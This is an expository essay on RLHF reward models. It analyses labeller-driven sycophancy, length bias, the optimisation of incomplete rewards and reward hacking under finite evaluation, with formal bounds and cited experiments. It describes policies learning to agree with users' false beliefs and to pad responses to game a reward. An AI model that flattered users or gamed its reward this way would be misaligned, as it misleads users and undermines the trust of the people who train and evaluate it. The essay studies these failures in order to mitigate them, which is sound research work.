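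They suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. An agreeing response can feel more supportive, even to a labeller who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the labeller may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but this is a conjecture they didn't test. A balanced set of prompts would not remove the bias, because labellers who favour whatever the user believes will reward agreement on both sides of a political question.

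### Where limited capacity enters

Real reward models don't match the labellers' probabilities exactly. Let ε be the average absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If δ = 0.1 and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, the last term is 0.56. The bound then guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if B is above 0.56, which corresponds to labellers choosing agreement about 64% of the time.

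Shapira and colleagues derive the bound for preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't fit, assuming unlimited capacity. But their proof uses only the size of the prediction error, so the bound also applies when the reward model's network is too small or its embedding is too coarse. The same steps give an upper limit of B + ε / (δ(1 − δ)), so limited capacity can hide a bias that labellers have or create one that they don't have.

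For example, suppose the embedding records whether a response agrees with the user but not whether the user is right. Users are right on 60% of prompts, and labellers prefer agreement 90% of the time on these. On the other 40%, they prefer it 30% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns the average, 66%, and scores agreement 0.66 higher on every prompt. If the base policy agrees with half of the false beliefs, the ideal policy at β = 1 agrees with 66% of them. A reward model that could recognise false beliefs would have reduced this to 30%. The sycophancy comes entirely from the embedding, because labellers mostly preferred corrections when the user was wrong.

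A better embedding can't fix every error. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses, two agreeing and two correcting, for which B is 0.32 but the best possible Bradley–Terry scores favour correction by 0.07. The labellers' preferences among three of the four form a cycle, so no set of scores can match them.

### Tests on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from factual tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128 responses.

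The mean gap favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for the three reward models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no evidence that a larger reward model avoids the problem.

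The two sets of responses may differ in more than agreement. A model told to support the user may also write in a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Part of the gap may therefore come from a preference for style.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the rest. This is partly expected, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that other models wrote under special instructions, and it still predicted the direction of change for a policy without those instructions. A public PPO-trained version of this policy was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO. That comparison is weaker evidence, because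 it covers one training run and doesn't link the increase to the measured gaps.

### A penalty that stops the growth

Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). To keep the odds of agreement at their starting level, the penalty must make m₁ and m₀ equal, so

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. In the example with tactful corrections, λ is 0.40 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1. A penalty equal to the mean gap of 0.7 would be too large in both cases.

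Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest sufficient correction. Among policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, the penalised one has the smallest KL divergence to the target policy of ordinary training. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting responses but leaves the relative probabilities within each group as the original reward would set them.

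They did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. They also propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising, because a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts.

Either version needs a detector for agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief. The second is needed because users are often right, and removing a general agreement direction from a reward head also reduced agreement with correct suggestions. A policy could also learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out facts that contradict them. The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so any sycophancy already in the base policy remains.

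### A small preference for length

Length is a second example, with more evidence from training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models and policies on three open datasets. People labelled the comparisons in WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions. The labels in Stack, a set of technical questions, came from users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected responses under different instructions, so no person compared them.

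| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight responses to the same prompt. For the last row, the researchers grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, response lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so the 2% is rough. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

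The dataset with the mildest length imbalance produced the strongest correlation between length and score. This can happen because a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much it rises. If longer responses win 55.7% of the time, a reward model that learned nothing else would score them only 0.23 higher, but its scores would depend on length alone. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, so it had learned little else that could weaken the correlation.

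Training can then turn this small gap into a large change. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04, which corresponds to β = 25. If half of the base policy's responses were long and the rest short, a gap of 0.23 would raise the long share to 99.7% under the ideal policy. Real training stops well before that, but even a small fraction of this shift would push the long share above the 55.7% in the labels.

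The reward models gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When they strongly favoured one response, it was usually the longer one, including in most cases where they were confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, has a disproportionate effect on training.

Rebalancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation with length on Stack. After PPO, the policy's responses were shorter than before, at 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62. Balancing therefore helped most where the labels contained other preferences that the reward model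 could learn.

To find out how much of PPO's benefit came from length, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. The resulting policies beat the original ones in 56%, 59% and 64% of simulated comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned reward. The language models used as judges may favour longer answers. But choosing the longest of eight responses won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, so length alone does not explain all of the gain. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the policy to write more descriptive answers.

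A larger reward model may have the same problem. In *Patterning in Practice*, a 9-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% on the RM-Bench pairs where the better answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and 42.4% where it was plainer. Reweighting the training pairs raised the score on the plainer answers by 14.2 points and lowered the other by 14.0, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The network and the set of pairs stayed the same, so the network already had the capacity to rely less on style, and the weighting of the pairs determined how much it did.

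Some preference for length may also be genuine. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the true correlation is zero, because people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### When the reward omits something people value

A policy that writes longer responses may make them worse in ways that the reward doesn't measure, such as by making them harder to read. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They represent the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as a video platform's revenue, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community, and a machine optimises a reward that depends on only some of them.

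More of any attribute makes people better off but uses up limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes, and get a higher reward.

The final state isn't necessarily bad for people, so the main theorem adds two conditions. First, any change in the attributes must become either impossible or very harmful if it goes far enough. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes people below it, no matter which attributes the reward includes, as long as it omits at least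 one.

Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two attributes, x and y. People value x + y, but the reward counts only x, and the possible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state for people is x = y = 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If y can't go below zero, optimising the reward leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total of 4.25 is worse than a starting point of (3, 3) but better than (2, 2). If y could fall to −100, the total would be about −96, and x would be only 0.07 higher than with y at zero.

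The size of the harm therefore depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any utility with a lowest possible value, although an incomplete reward can clearly do harm there too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimisation then eventually leaves people worse off than they were, but not arbitrarily worse off. This result is more realistic for a single response from a language model, because qualities such as accuracy and readability can't fall without limit.

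### Why some omitted qualities rise first

The covariance identity explains both this theory's result and the earlier length example, which seems to contradict it. In that example, the reward ignored correctness, but correctness rose because the base policy's longer responses were more often correct. An omitted quality stays the same if it is unrelated to the score, rises if it tends to accompany high values of exp(βr), and falls if it competes with what the reward measures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, qualities compete for limited resources, and optimisation continues until this competition determines the outcome.

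The same quality can do both in turn. Suppose a base policy writes three kinds of response:

| Response | Share under the base policy | Score | Omitted quality present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 60% | 0 | No |
| Balanced | 35% | 1 | Yes |
| One-sided | 5% | 2 | No |

At β = 1, the share of responses with the omitted quality rises from 35% to 50%, because balanced responses replace careless ones. The share falls to 25% at β = 3 and 5% at β = 5, as one-sided responses replace the balanced ones. A developer who checked the omitted quality only after light optimisation would conclude that the reward was improving it.

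In a language model, two things limit the fall. The ideal policy only reweights responses that the base policy already produces, so it can't do worse than the worst of them. The KL penalty also stops the policy from moving entirely to the highest-scoring responses. Its effect is a rough version of one remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, holding the omitted attributes fixed. But the penalty doesn't depend on which attributes the reward omits, so it restrains all changes, including good ones.

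Their other remedy is to update the reward regularly to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Neth objects that this requires developers to measure every attribute, and that they used an incomplete reward because doing so was difficult. A more modest rule is to stop optimising as soon as things seem to be getting worse, then revise the reward. In RLHF, new human judgements of the policy's own responses could provide that warning if the judges notice the missing quality.

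A reward that increases with every attribute people value can still lead to bad outcomes if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*). In their example, a restaurant's AI is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards of this kind are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. More generally, if no attribute of a state can rise without another falling, some reward that counts every attribute will lead to that state, however little people value it. Cross and colleagues prove that such rewards exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one.

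### Does a single score control only one quality?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that a reward model with one output can control almost nothing. They describe a response by N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. The AI has limited effort to divide among the qualities, and more effort on any one of them brings diminishing returns. Let w_i be the true importance of quality i, r_i its weight in the evaluation, and s the degree to which the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour. (The paper writes λ for s.) The AI then acts as if the importance of quality i were

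s·r_i + (1 − s)·w_i if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − s)·w_i if not.

The omitted qualities lose the most weight relative to their true importance, so they tend to get too little effort. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only the first, and s = 0.5. If the value of effort grows with its square root and r₁ = w₁ = 1, the AI puts 80% of its effort into the first quality and 20% into the second. This produces about 5% less total value than an even split, which would be best.

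Because effort is limited, a covered quality can get too little of it even when its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true importance. This contradicts Wang and Huang's further claim that such a quality always gets too much. Suppose three qualities each have a true importance of 1, and the evaluation gives the first a weight of 1.1, the second a weight of 5 and the third none. With s = 0.5 and square-root returns again, the first gets about 11% of the effort instead of a third, because so much goes to the second. Whether sycophancy or length grows at the expense of another quality therefore depends on all the weights.

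Wang and Huang make their claim about single scores when they discuss AI agents that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. For example, 10 tools form 45 pairs, while 100 tools form 4,950. Wang and Huang argue that a single reward model judging the whole result can't replace these separate checks, because a model with one output provides only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), however many parameters it has. An agent can then improve only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the score doesn't control any direction at right angles to it.

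This argument is mistaken because one output can depend on many qualities. Even a linear reward head can compute one score from many features. In Wang and Huang's model, the AI maximises one weighted sum of all N qualities. If the evaluation weighted every quality in proportion to its true importance, maximising this sum would lead the AI to the best division of effort. In the two-quality example, a score that counted both qualities equally would produce the even split.

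The policy can learn about many qualities even though each response gets only one score, because it receives scores for thousands of different responses. If the score is a weighted sum of N qualities plus a constant, the scores of N + 1 suitably varied responses are enough to work out every weight.

The claim is still partly correct because a single score has limited rank, even though it can reflect many qualities. A change that raises one quality and lowers another by an offsetting amount leaves the score the same, so the reward doesn't discourage it. The score also makes the same trade-off between qualities for every user, unless the input contains information about the user.

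Their result about omitted qualities applies when the embedding contains no information about a quality or the head gives it no weight. They concede that, even then, improving a covered quality may also improve an omitted one. For instance, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward that measures only accuracy may still improve coherence until the two begin to compete.
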